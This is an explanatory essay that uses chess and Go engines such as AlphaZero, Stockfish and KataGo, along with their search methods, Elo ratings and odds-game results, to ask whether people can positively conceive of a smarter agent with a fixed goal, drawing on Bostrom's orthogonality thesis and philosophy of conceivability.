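# Superhuman game-playing systems as examples of an agent smarter than humans

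## The question and the systems it is about

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a board position and returns a move. The strongest engines have beaten the best human players for years, and their makers built them to win. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that an engine gives ordinary people a real example of something otherwise abstract, an agent that has a fixed goal and is smarter than they are. Do people who watch an engine, lose to it and study its games get an idea of such an agent, or do they only learn what it is like to face a very good calculator?

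The answer matters because of the orthogonality thesis, a claim about minds no one has yet encountered. Bostrom (2012) proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns what is logically possible. It allows minor exceptions (a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal), and it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing. Bostrom grants that such minds might be opaque to human analysis in some respects. Some people doubt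 that we can form any idea of them at all, beyond finding no contradiction in the description. If they are right, we can state the thesis but hardly picture the minds it describes, and game-playing engines would be useful as a real case small enough to study.

### The two games

Chess players move pieces on a board of 64 squares and win by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. Many games end in a draw, for instance when the same position occurs three times or when fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Players measure material in pawns. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. A player who gives up material on purpose makes a sacrifice. A stronger player who starts with a piece missing gives odds.

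In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the stones never move. A connected group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. An opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Komi was 7.5 points in the 2016 match described in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), and the half point rules out a tie. Go players give odds as handicap stones, which are free moves for the weaker player at the start.

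Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. In principle a computer could find it by trying every sequence of moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, put a typical chess game at about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves in length, and a typical Go game at about 250 and 150. That makes more than 10^123 sequences for chess and nearly 10^360 for Go. Exact answers exist only for positions with very few pieces. Regan describes 140 terabytes of tables that give perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. For other positions, an engine has to shorten the search. It can stop a line of play early and estimate who stands better, and it can leave some moves unexamined. The engines below differ mainly in how they do these two things.

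### Six engines

- Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, using special hardware and an evaluation formula written by hand.
- AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, became in October 2015 the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, among the best players of the previous decade.
- AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with nothing but the rules to start from. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.
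- Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have developed since 2008. The Stockfish team released version 19 in September 2026, and it continues to win the engine championships.
- Leela Chess Zero, first released in January 2018, is a volunteer project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess and publishes the code.
- KataGo is an open-source Go engine that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced. It surpassed an earlier AlphaZero replication, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of the computation, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as the strongest Go program then open to the public.

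### How AlphaZero and its relatives choose a move

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo work in much the same way. Each uses a neural network that takes in the position and produces two outputs. The policy output assigns each legal move a probability of being worth playing. The value output estimates the expected result, which AlphaZero measures on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. AlphaGo used two separate networks for these, called the policy network and the value network. Its successor AlphaGo Zero merged them into one, and later engines kept that design, but the two names remain useful for the two parts.

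The network's output is a first guess, made without playing out any moves. A tree search then tests it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the procedure for AlphaGo Zero. The program runs many simulations from the current position, and each has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, picking one at each position by the rule below, until it arrives at a position it has not yet evaluated.
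2. It runs the network on that position, which yields a value and a probability for each possible next move.
3. It goes back up the path and updates the record of every move along it with the new value, counted from the side of whoever made the move.

The rule in the first step goes by the name PUCT. In position *s* the program takes the move *a* with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c_{puct}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

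*N(s,a)* is the number of simulations that have taken move *a* from position *s*. The sum under the root adds these counts over all legal moves *b*. *Q(s,a)* is the average value those simulations returned, and *P(s,a)* is the probability the policy network gives to move *a*. The constant *c_puct* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often. Wu used 1.1 in KataGo.

The first term is the move's average value in the simulations so far, so it favors moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus that starts large for moves the policy network rates highly. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly when the search tries others instead. The policy network therefore has the most influence at the beginning, and the average values come to dominate as simulations accumulate.

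When the simulations run out, the engine plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because an average over two or three simulations may be a fluke. A move collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays good as the search goes deeper.

The search can overturn the policy network's first choice, as in this invented example. The policy network assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to three candidate moves, A, B and C, and *c_puct* is 1. The table shows the state of the search after 16 and 100 simulations.

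| Move | P | Visits after 16 | Average Q | Score | Visits after 100 | Average Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.318 | 15 | −0.15 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 83 | 0.20 | 0.236 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.100 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.233 |

After 16 simulations A and B have the same average, and A leads because of its higher probability. Its score is 0.10 + 0.60 × 4/11, or 0.318, where the 4 is the square root of 16. The next simulation goes through A, one move deeper than before, and finds a strong reply for the opponent that the first guess had missed. That simulation and the four later ones through A return −0.65 on average, lowering A's overall average to −0.15. B's average holds up as the search goes deeper. By the hundredth simulation B has 83 visits and the engine plays it, although the policy network gave A twice the probability.

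In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues traced AlphaZero's search in one position from a game against Stockfish, with snapshots from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search considered pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed a different pawn, to d5. Search adds a lot to playing strength overall. When Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero's network play its most probable move without search, it rated 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, against 5,185 for the full program.

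### How they learn

The same search also serves as the teacher. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and so with random play. It then played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move (AlphaZero ran 800). For every position the program stored the share of visits each move had received, written **π**, and, once the game was over, the result *z*. Training then adjusted the weights θ to reduce this quantity:

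$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted value *v* and the actual result. The second is smallest when the policy network's probabilities **p** match the visit shares from the search. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise the training games.

In the example above, training would push the policy network's probabilities from 60, 30 and 10 per cent towards 15, 83 and 2. The next time a similar position arose, the network would favour B from the start, and the search could use its simulations to explore the moves that follow B. Since the search usually picks better moves than the network alone, training the network to copy the search improves it, and a better network improves the next search. To keep training from settling too early on familiar moves,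 the programs mix random noise into the probabilities at the start of each training search. The noise has a weight of one quarter in both AlphaGo Zero and KataGo.

The self-play loop needs many games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. This took only nine hours because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the games. They used the same learning method for each game but trained a separate copy of the network, so the AlphaZero that plays chess cannot play Go.

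Wu reduced the computation needed to train KataGo partly by having the network predict more things. A win or loss alone gives little information about where a game went wrong. KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end, so a wrong prediction about one corner produces a correction about that corner.

Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from games between people on an online server, until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, and then trained it further through self-play. The AlphaGo Zero team later tested what human games contribute by using them to train a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's. This second network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Silver and colleagues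 thought self-play might have led to a strategy different in kind from the human one.

### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish and Deep Blue belong to an older family of engines built on alpha-beta search, which is based on minimax. The engine looks a number of moves ahead, scores the position at the end of each line, and works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the highest score available and its opponent the lowest. Each move's score is then what the engine can secure against the best reply it has found.

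Alpha-beta gets the same answer while examining fewer positions. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, suppose the engine examines B first and finds that the opponent's best reply still leaves it at +0.20. It then turns to A, and the first reply it tries leaves it at −0.65. The opponent can play that reply or a stronger one, so A is worth −0.65 at most. That is already worse than B, so the engine drops A without examining any other reply. Regan calculates that in a typical chess position, with 30 to 40 legal moves, these cutoffs reduce the effective number of branches at each step to about six if the moves are well ordered. Cutoffs come early only if the engine tries good moves early, so engines search one move deep, then two, then three, and use each round to sort the moves for the next.

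To save more computation, Stockfish searches moves that rank low in this order less deeply, so it can miss a strong move that looks bad at first. But it extends any line that stops in the middle of an exchange of pieces, because a material count taken halfway through a trade means little.

The number at the end of each line comes from the evaluation function. For most of Stockfish's history this was a handwritten formula that added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. In August 2020, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the developers added a small neural network that does the same job and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. They removed the formula altogether in version 16.1. A score of +1 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn, but since version 15.1 Stockfish has tied it to the likelihood of winning.

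So the two families are less separate than they were. According to the Stockfish team's notes for version 18, the training of its networks can draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, so an alpha-beta engine now evaluates positions using judgements first learned by AlphaZero's method. Stockfish no longer runs on rules that grandmasters wrote down, as it did in 2019.

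The searches still differ, most visibly in how much they examine. In the 2018 tests, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Stockfish 18 exceeds 500 million on the best hardware. According to *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional engine tens of millions.

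Alpha-beta and AlphaZero's search also handle errors differently. Alpha-beta chooses a move based on a single line of best play, so one badly misjudged position at the end of that line can decide the move. AlphaZero's search averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined after a move, and the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues suggests that this lets the network's errors largely cancel out. However, averaging also makes the search slower to respond to a single refutation. In the example, alpha-beta discarded A after one reply refuted it, whereas the averaging search went back to A four more times.

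## What it would mean to conceive of a smarter agent positively

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of conceivability. A statement is negatively conceivable when a priori reasoning, which doesn't rely on observation, cannot rule it out. It is positively conceivable when someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. "There is a flying pig" is conceivable in both senses, since a priori reasoning cannot rule out flying pigs and people can picture one.

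Imagining that a statement is true takes more than supposing it. Trogdon's *What is non-perceptual positive conceivability?* summarizes Chalmers's 2002 definition: a person has to represent a particular situation and judge that it makes the statement true. The situation must also be coherent, so that one could keep adding details without reaching a contradiction. The person does not need to form a mental picture of it. People can imagine Germany winning the Second World War by thinking of its armies winning certain battles and overrunning the Allied forces, although no single image shows all that.

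Chalmers also distinguishes what seems conceivable after some thought (prima facie conceivability) from what would still seem conceivable after perfect reasoning (ideal conceivability). For example, nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position in chess. We cannot rule out either answer, so both are prima facie negatively conceivable. But the rules of chess determine the answer, and perfect reasoning would rule out one of the two.

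Positive conceptions can fail in the same way. An engine that wins every game it plays, whoever the opponent, is impossible, because it and a copy of itself could not both win a game against each other. Yet it is easy to imagine such an engine beating one champion after another.

Someone trying to conceive of White's forced win might also imagine the wrong thing, such as experts announcing that they have found it. Their announcement would be good evidence for a forced win, but experts can be mistaken, and picturing the announcement gives the person no more idea of how White wins.

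### A polygon and a forced mate

How much does a positive conception have to contain? In the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes compared a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He understood both just as easily, but he could picture only the triangle clearly. His image of the chiliagon was confused. He would have had the same image of a figure with ten thousand sides, and it didn't help him find out how the two differ.

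Yet a chiliagon is surely positively conceivable. Anyone who knows the definition can work out that each angle of a regular chiliagon measures 180 − 360/1,000 = 179.64 degrees, while each angle of a regular figure with ten thousand sides measures 179.964 degrees. Trogdon asks what makes a conception positive when no mental image is involved. The chiliagon suggests that part of the answer is being able to use the idea to work out how the thing differs from other things. An idea of a smarter agent would pass this test if we could use it to work out something about how the agent differs from us, beyond the fact that it does better.

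Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a harder case. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The child asks why, and the players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They show how on the board, but the child cannot follow. Further tests show that the child can understand simple forced mates but will never understand this one. The explanation uses only things the child knows about, such as kings, moves and checks, but the child lacks the capacity to put them together.

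Adults are in a similar position when a proof is too long to grasp as a whole. They can check any step and have good reason to believe the theorem without understanding why it is true. Similarly, a chess player can look up every move of a winning line in a computer table of perfect endgame play without understanding the purpose of the moves.

The child who can't follow the mate in four still has some idea of it, because shorter mates have shown the child that a mate is a series of threats that leaves the other side no escape. So a person can have a positive conception of a kind of thing, based on easy examples, without being able to follow a difficult one. When people offer engines as examples of a smarter agent, their argument depends on something like this being true of intelligence.

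### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can reply that the child at least starts with real examples of forced mates, whereas "smarter than us" only compares a mind with ours, without describing the mind itself. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defines AI+ as artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ as artificial intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. The definitions are good enough for Chalmers's purpose, which is to examine whether AI+ would lead to AI++, but they give us very little to imagine because they only place a mind on a scale.

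Not every relational description has this problem. We can picture a tower taller than any yet built because we know what height is and can imagine more of it. More intelligence presumably shows in better thoughts, and to fill those in we would have to think them. The sceptic therefore argues that to conceive of a smarter agent positively, we must be able to work out what it would think and do, and that anyone who could do so would be as smart as the agent. Since we are not, the sceptic concludes that our idea of it stays negative.

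Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, met this difficulty when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The LessWrong entry *Vinge law* quotes his account, in which the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or (a later addition) senile. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

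One loophole in the law, observed by the novelist Larry Niven, is that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. However, this only makes the character faster than the author, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, held that speed is the less interesting part. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly" superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be something more, but he found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach one human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence describes only the weak kind.

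That is a problem for anyone hoping to learn about strong superhumanity from a chess engine. Stockfish examines far more positions than a grandmaster, so its advantage could be mostly speed. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish in their 2018 match while searching far fewer positions, so some of AlphaZero's advantage must have come from better judgement about which moves to examine and which side stood better.

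Philosophers have a more general version of the sceptic's worry. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey can understand things a rat cannot, and people can understand things a monkey cannot. McGinn sees no reason to think the series ends with us. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it, as electrons are real although monkeys cannot understand them, and a mind may recognise a problem whose solution it could never formulate. McGinn believes humans are closed in this way to how brains produce consciousness. A sceptic about smarter agents could similarly argue that their reasoning may depend on concepts we cannot form.

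Even if it doesn't, the sceptic can still appeal to Edward's child. Thomas Nagel argued that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old cannot conceive of some things that we can, and that beings as far above us as we are above them might conceive of things that we cannot. Nagel took Donald Davidson to be an opponent, because Davidson denied that another language could express truths that ours cannot. Edward replies that both could be right, because we might be unable to follow a superior being's thoughts even if they translated word for word into English.

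These limits need not hide a smarter agent's goal from us. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things people mean when they call a machine's mind alien. It may be more capable than we are, have goals that diverge from ours, or have ideas that we were unlikely to think of. None of these requires a concept that humans cannot have. Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand has a very strange goal, but a child could describe it. The sceptic's case therefore applies mainly to the intelligence of a "smart agent with a fixed goal", and much less to its goal.

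Pierucci and colleagues also consider the possibility that a language model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction inside the model, change it and measure the effects without ever being able to say what it stands for. They argue that there are more possible distinctions than finite human descriptions could cover, but leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models use any of the ones we can't describe.

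Others expect humans to be able to understand more. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends a view it calls explanatory optimism. The strong version holds that people could understand a more capable system, despite their limited memory, speed and attention, if they had enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry answer McGinn by distinguishing two failures. We may be unable to represent the right answer at all, or we may be able to represent it but unable to get an intuitive sense of it by imagining it. The second failure can be harmless, as with the chiliagon, a thousand-sided polygon that we can define but not picture.

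The first step of the sceptic's argument is the weakest. We do not usually fill in every detail of what we conceive. We can imagine Germany winning the war without working out where each division went. We only need to know what kind of detail is missing and have reason to think that someone could supply it consistently. The sceptic can fairly answer that we know what armies do but have no such knowledge of superhuman minds in general. In chess and Go, though, we know a good deal about the missing detail, because it consists of legal moves, threats, replies and judgements about who stands better, which people have studied for centuries.

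### The argument from engines

The claim that engines give us a positive conception of a smarter agent with a fixed goal rests on four premises.

1. Engines are better than any human at their game.
2. An engine is an agent with a fixed goal.
3. People can grasp what an engine's superiority consists in, and not only that it wins.
4. What they grasp carries over to an agent that is smarter than humans in general.

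If all four premises are true, people who study engines can form a positive conception of an agent that is smarter than humans in general and has a fixed goal. The following sections test each premise in turn.

Each premise answers a different objection. If engines were only about as good as the best people, studying them would reveal nothing about superiority. If an engine is not an agent, its users learn about a powerful tool, as astronomers learn about a telescope. If people know only that the engine wins, they have an example of something "smarter than us" but no understanding of what makes it smarter. And if their understanding applies only to chess, they have a positive conception of a superhuman chess player, which is less than the argument promises.

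Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension, because the argument needs lessons that are specific enough to have content and general enough to apply outside the game. A player who learns from an engine when a rook is worth more on an open file than an extra pawn has learned something substantive, but only about rooks. The lesson that the engine "sees further" applies to any smarter agent, but it does little more than repeat the relational label. A possible example of a lesson that meets both requirements is that a stronger agent may accept a loss everyone can see for the sake of a gain its opponent cannot yet see. A chess player can learn exactly what this means from particular sacrifices, even though the lesson is not specific to chess. Whether there are many lessons like it is an empirical question.

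Stockfish beats every human at chess, so no argument from conceivability is needed to show that such a system is possible. This holds even if no one understands any of its moves. The example leaves open whether Stockfish is an agent with a goal in the sense the argument requires.

We need arguments from conceivability when we move from game-playing systems to the minds the orthogonality thesis describes, because we have no agreed example of such a mind. Chalmers holds that positively conceiving of something is a better guide to whether it is possible than merely failing to find a contradiction in it. For example, no one knows whether White can force a win in chess. We find no contradiction in either answer, but one of them is impossible. Positively conceiving of a general agent with a fixed goal would therefore support the orthogonality thesis better than simply seeing nothing wrong with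 the thesis.

Conceiving of a smarter agent positively would support only the claim that such an agent is logically possible, which is all the thesis concerns. We can conceive of an object that travels faster than a billion metres per second, though the laws of physics forbid it.

### Four degrees of understanding

Premise 3 is about grasping what an engine's superiority consists in, which people can do more or less fully. The table lists four degrees of this understanding, from easiest to hardest. The ordering is original to this report. The last column uses the invented position from the previous section, in which the engine at first rated move A best, then found a strong reply to it and played B.

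| Degree | What the person can do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the result | Say who will win without knowing how | A spectator expects the engine to win |
| Seeing a move's merit afterwards | Explain why the move was good once the engine has played it | The spectator looks at the reply to A and sees why B was better |
| Using the idea | Find a move of the same kind in a new position without help | In another game, the spectator avoids a natural move because a similar reply refutes it |
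| Predicting the moves | Say in advance what the engine will play, including where strong players would choose differently | The spectator names B before the engine plays it |

The order is rough. Anyone can predict that an engine will recapture a queen, and a player may use an idea well without being able to explain it. Still, the degrees need different evidence. Match results can justify a prediction that the engine will win, but not a claim about whether anyone understands its play.

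Edward's child understands the least of the four. Told that a mate is coming, the child can predict the result but cannot see why the moves are good, even after a demonstration. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) puts all of us in roughly the same position relative to much stronger systems. Its main example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. According to the paper, people can check that such a system succeeds but cannot understand how, so they memorise its results as rules of thumb.

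This argument depends on whether the strategy is irreducibly complex. According to the paper, to understand a move we have to break it down into steps small enough for a human mind, and an irreducibly complex strategy has no such steps. We can investigate whether a particular move depends on such a strategy. Memorising and understanding also lead to different behaviour. A player who has only memorised an engine's move can repeat it in the same position, or in one that looks the same. When the position changes so that the move no longer works, a player who understands the idea will notice and choose something else. The third degree therefore requires a new position.

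The sceptic is right that a weaker player cannot reliably predict a stronger player's moves. As the LessWrong entry on Vinge's law notes, someone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play equally good chess by making those moves. But if a positive conception required such prediction, a club player could have no positive conception of a grandmaster, which is hard to believe. Club players follow annotated games, see why a sacrifice worked and sometimes try the idea themselves, so they know much more about a grandmaster's strength than that the grandmaster wins. Premise 3 is true if people can come to know engines in the same way, by seeing the merit of their moves and using the ideas.

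## How much better than people the systems are

A top chess engine beats grandmasters so reliably on even terms that we learn little from counting its wins about how far ahead it is. Testing premise 1 requires a finer measure. Chess ratings are one. Another, available in both games, is how large a handicap the engine must be given before a person has an even chance.

### What the ratings imply

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating *R_A* and player B has *R_B*, A's expected score per game is

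$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each expect half a point per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects 0.76 of a point, and one rated 400 points higher expects 0.91, ten times the opponent's 0.09.

The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish an Elo rating of 3,700, which is 818 points above the human record of 2,882, Magnus Carlsen's peak. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen's expected score at that peak would be 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 0.9 per cent, which is roughly one point from 112 games. According to the essay, that point would almost certainly come from two draws, because top players draw so often.

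These figures are less exact than they look. After each game a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* the expected score and *K* a constant, usually between 10 and 40 for people. The results therefore determine only the differences between players who have met, directly or through a chain of shared opponents. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list would not change any prediction. People and engines earn their ratings in separate pools, with few serious games between them, so the true gap could be well above or below 818 points. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 comes from a third list, which DeepMind made for Go programs, and cannot be compared with Stockfish's rating.

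Even on a shared list, the formula would be unreliable for mismatches this large. Elo originally assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. For a player who is 200 points ahead, the bell curve and the formula above both give an expected score of 76 per cent. At a gap of 818 points, the weaker player's expected score is 0.2 per cent on the bell curve and 0.9 per cent on the formula. A champion would have to play Stockfish many hundreds of times to show which is closer, and nobody has a reason to play that many games.

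Silver, Hubert and colleagues' paper on AlphaZero reports a 2018 match of 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero won about 26 games for each one it lost, but with so many draws its score was only 57.45 per cent. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 52 rating points, a small fraction of the gap between either engine and a human champion. Stockfish has improved a great deal since then. One estimate put the rating of version 14, from 2021, at 3,549.

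Draws also limit what ratings can measure. Many players believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who avoids decisive mistakes, and an engine could become much better at finding strong moves while gaining few rating points against other engines. Odds games avoid this problem because the stronger side starts from a position it ought to lose.

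### Chess with pieces missing

One amateur tested how many pieces he had to remove from Stockfish 14's side before he could beat it. He estimated his rating at about 1,100, which by the formula gave him roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning on even terms. He played the engine's strongest setting on the website Lichess, where it took about a second per move. The table gives material in pawns, with a knight or bishop rounded to 3, a rook to 5 and a queen to 9.

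| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material, Stockfish to amateur | Amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30 to 39 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 33 to 39 | Won about half |
| Rook | 34 to 39 | About 1 win in 50 games |
| Knight | 36 to 39 | Lost every game |

He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Stockfish started without its queen, so he began with 30 per cent more material. Once both sides had traded all their knights and bishops, he had 27 points of material to Stockfish's 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

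He found it far harder to win with an extra rook than with two extra bishops, though a rook is worth only one point less. Rooks start in the corners and usually do little until late in the game. Early on, he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time his extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. He lost about 20 games in a row before he got a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win.

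One person played all these games, and only a handful of them at some of the odds. If two missing bishops gave a player rated 1,100 an even chance against an engine rated 3,549, they made up for nearly 2,450 rating points. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many odds games with students, puts the value of an extra piece much lower. He is rated about 2,400 and thinks he breaks even when he gives a knight to a player rated about 1,800, so the knight is worth 600 points in that match-up. He thinks a player rated 1,400 can do the same against one rated 1,100, which makes the knight worth only 300. Weak players gain less from an extra piece because they are likely to lose one back.

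By Kaufman's estimate, odds of two bishops should have been far too little to save an amateur rated 1,100. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing an engine's rating with a person's. But the mismatch also suggests that Stockfish plays odds games much worse than its rating implies, and the way it searches explains why.

### An engine that expects perfect replies

Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will make the best reply. Suppose it is a rook down and has two moves to choose from. After the safe move, the opponent keeps the extra rook, and Stockfish scores the position at −5. After the risky move, one hard-to-find reply leaves Stockfish at −6, but any other reply lets it win the rook back. Stockfish scores the risky move at −6 and plays the safe one. That is the right choice against another engine, but against an amateur who would miss the hard reply nine times in ten, the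 risky move would usually win back the rook.

Engines that learn by self-play have a related weakness. They train mostly on games that start even, against an opponent exactly as strong as they are, so they get little practice at playing from far behind and none at guessing what a weaker player will overlook.

Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero specifically for odds games. Grandmasters used to beat ordinary Stockfish fairly easily at knight odds, and one scored 80 per cent at those odds against Komodo, another leading engine. Engines already did well with a smaller handicap. According to the essay on Stockfish, Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 after starting two pawns down. Players who have faced the new Leela versions on Lichess report that these versions easily beat grandmasters at knight odds. They choose theoretically unsound lines that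 the opponent can refute only with an exact sequence several moves deep.

These are players' impressions, so they don't support a precise figure. If they are even roughly right, though, the handicap an ordinary engine can give is only a lower bound on what an engine could give. A knight was too large a handicap for an engine trained only to play well from level positions, but not for one later trained to play a knight down.

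### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

The best measurement in Go comes from July 2026, when Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. People can no longer compete with the top engines on even terms, so the organisers chose a handicap and time limits meant to give both sides roughly equal chances (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

Shin took Black with two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. The Go teacher Nate Morse estimates that these terms were worth about 18 or 18.5 points to Shin (interview by the game designer Frank Lantz, in *go lives*). Shin also had much more time, with five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

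Shin lost the first game on 17 July. KataGo opened with a strange approach to one of the corners, and Shin concluded that it was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves. According to Morse, Shin became too defensive, fell behind where he needed to be, and then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre. He resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Shin had hoped to win all three games, but now he thought that winning even one would be hard.

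In the second game, two days later, Shin tried to leave KataGo as little open board as possible. He chose the "flying knife", one of the longest and most complicated joseki (standard sequences of corner moves), because it fills a large area early. He had memorised the correct answers, many of which professionals had learned from KataGo itself, and he left the corner with his lead largely intact. KataGo attacked mid-game, and for a while Shin thought he was losing, but he calmed himself, found the right reply and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. That made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

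The deciding game, on 21 July, was quieter. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), drawing on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a contest over territory with no major fighting in the middle of the board. That suited Shin, who had said beforehand that he would avoid fights. Around the 80th move of the game, he attacked along the top and built a large area of influence reaching into the centre, which he turned into territory. He then kept recounting the score until the end and won by 11.5 points.

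Winning with two stones does not make Shin the stronger player. If he began each game about 18.5 points ahead, he gave up 14 of those points in the second game and 7 in the third, so the same play from a level start would have lost both games by about those margins. This estimate is rough because each side would have played differently in an even game, and Shin was willing to give up an occasional point to keep the position simple. Morse notes that the third game, taken at face value, implies Shin could have made a close game of it with just the first move and no komi against him, which Morse calls absurd.

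There are good reasons for his doubt. FineArt, another strong Go engine, regularly gives professionals a two-stone handicap in casual online games, and Morse says it wins about 90 per cent of them, or slightly fewer against the very best players. But those games allow only a minute per move, and little is at stake. Before the match, experts in Korea thought a single win for Shin would be a success. Shin is also well ahead of his human rivals, and Morse thinks his lead is wider than Carlsen's in chess. KataGo's lead over an ordinary professional is therefore larger than its lead over Shin.

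The time limit might also have mattered, but players who discussed the match online disagreed about how much. Some thought 20 seconds was too short for KataGo to read deeply. Another player estimated that it could still run more than 100,000 simulations per move on the match hardware, far beyond the point where more search makes much difference.

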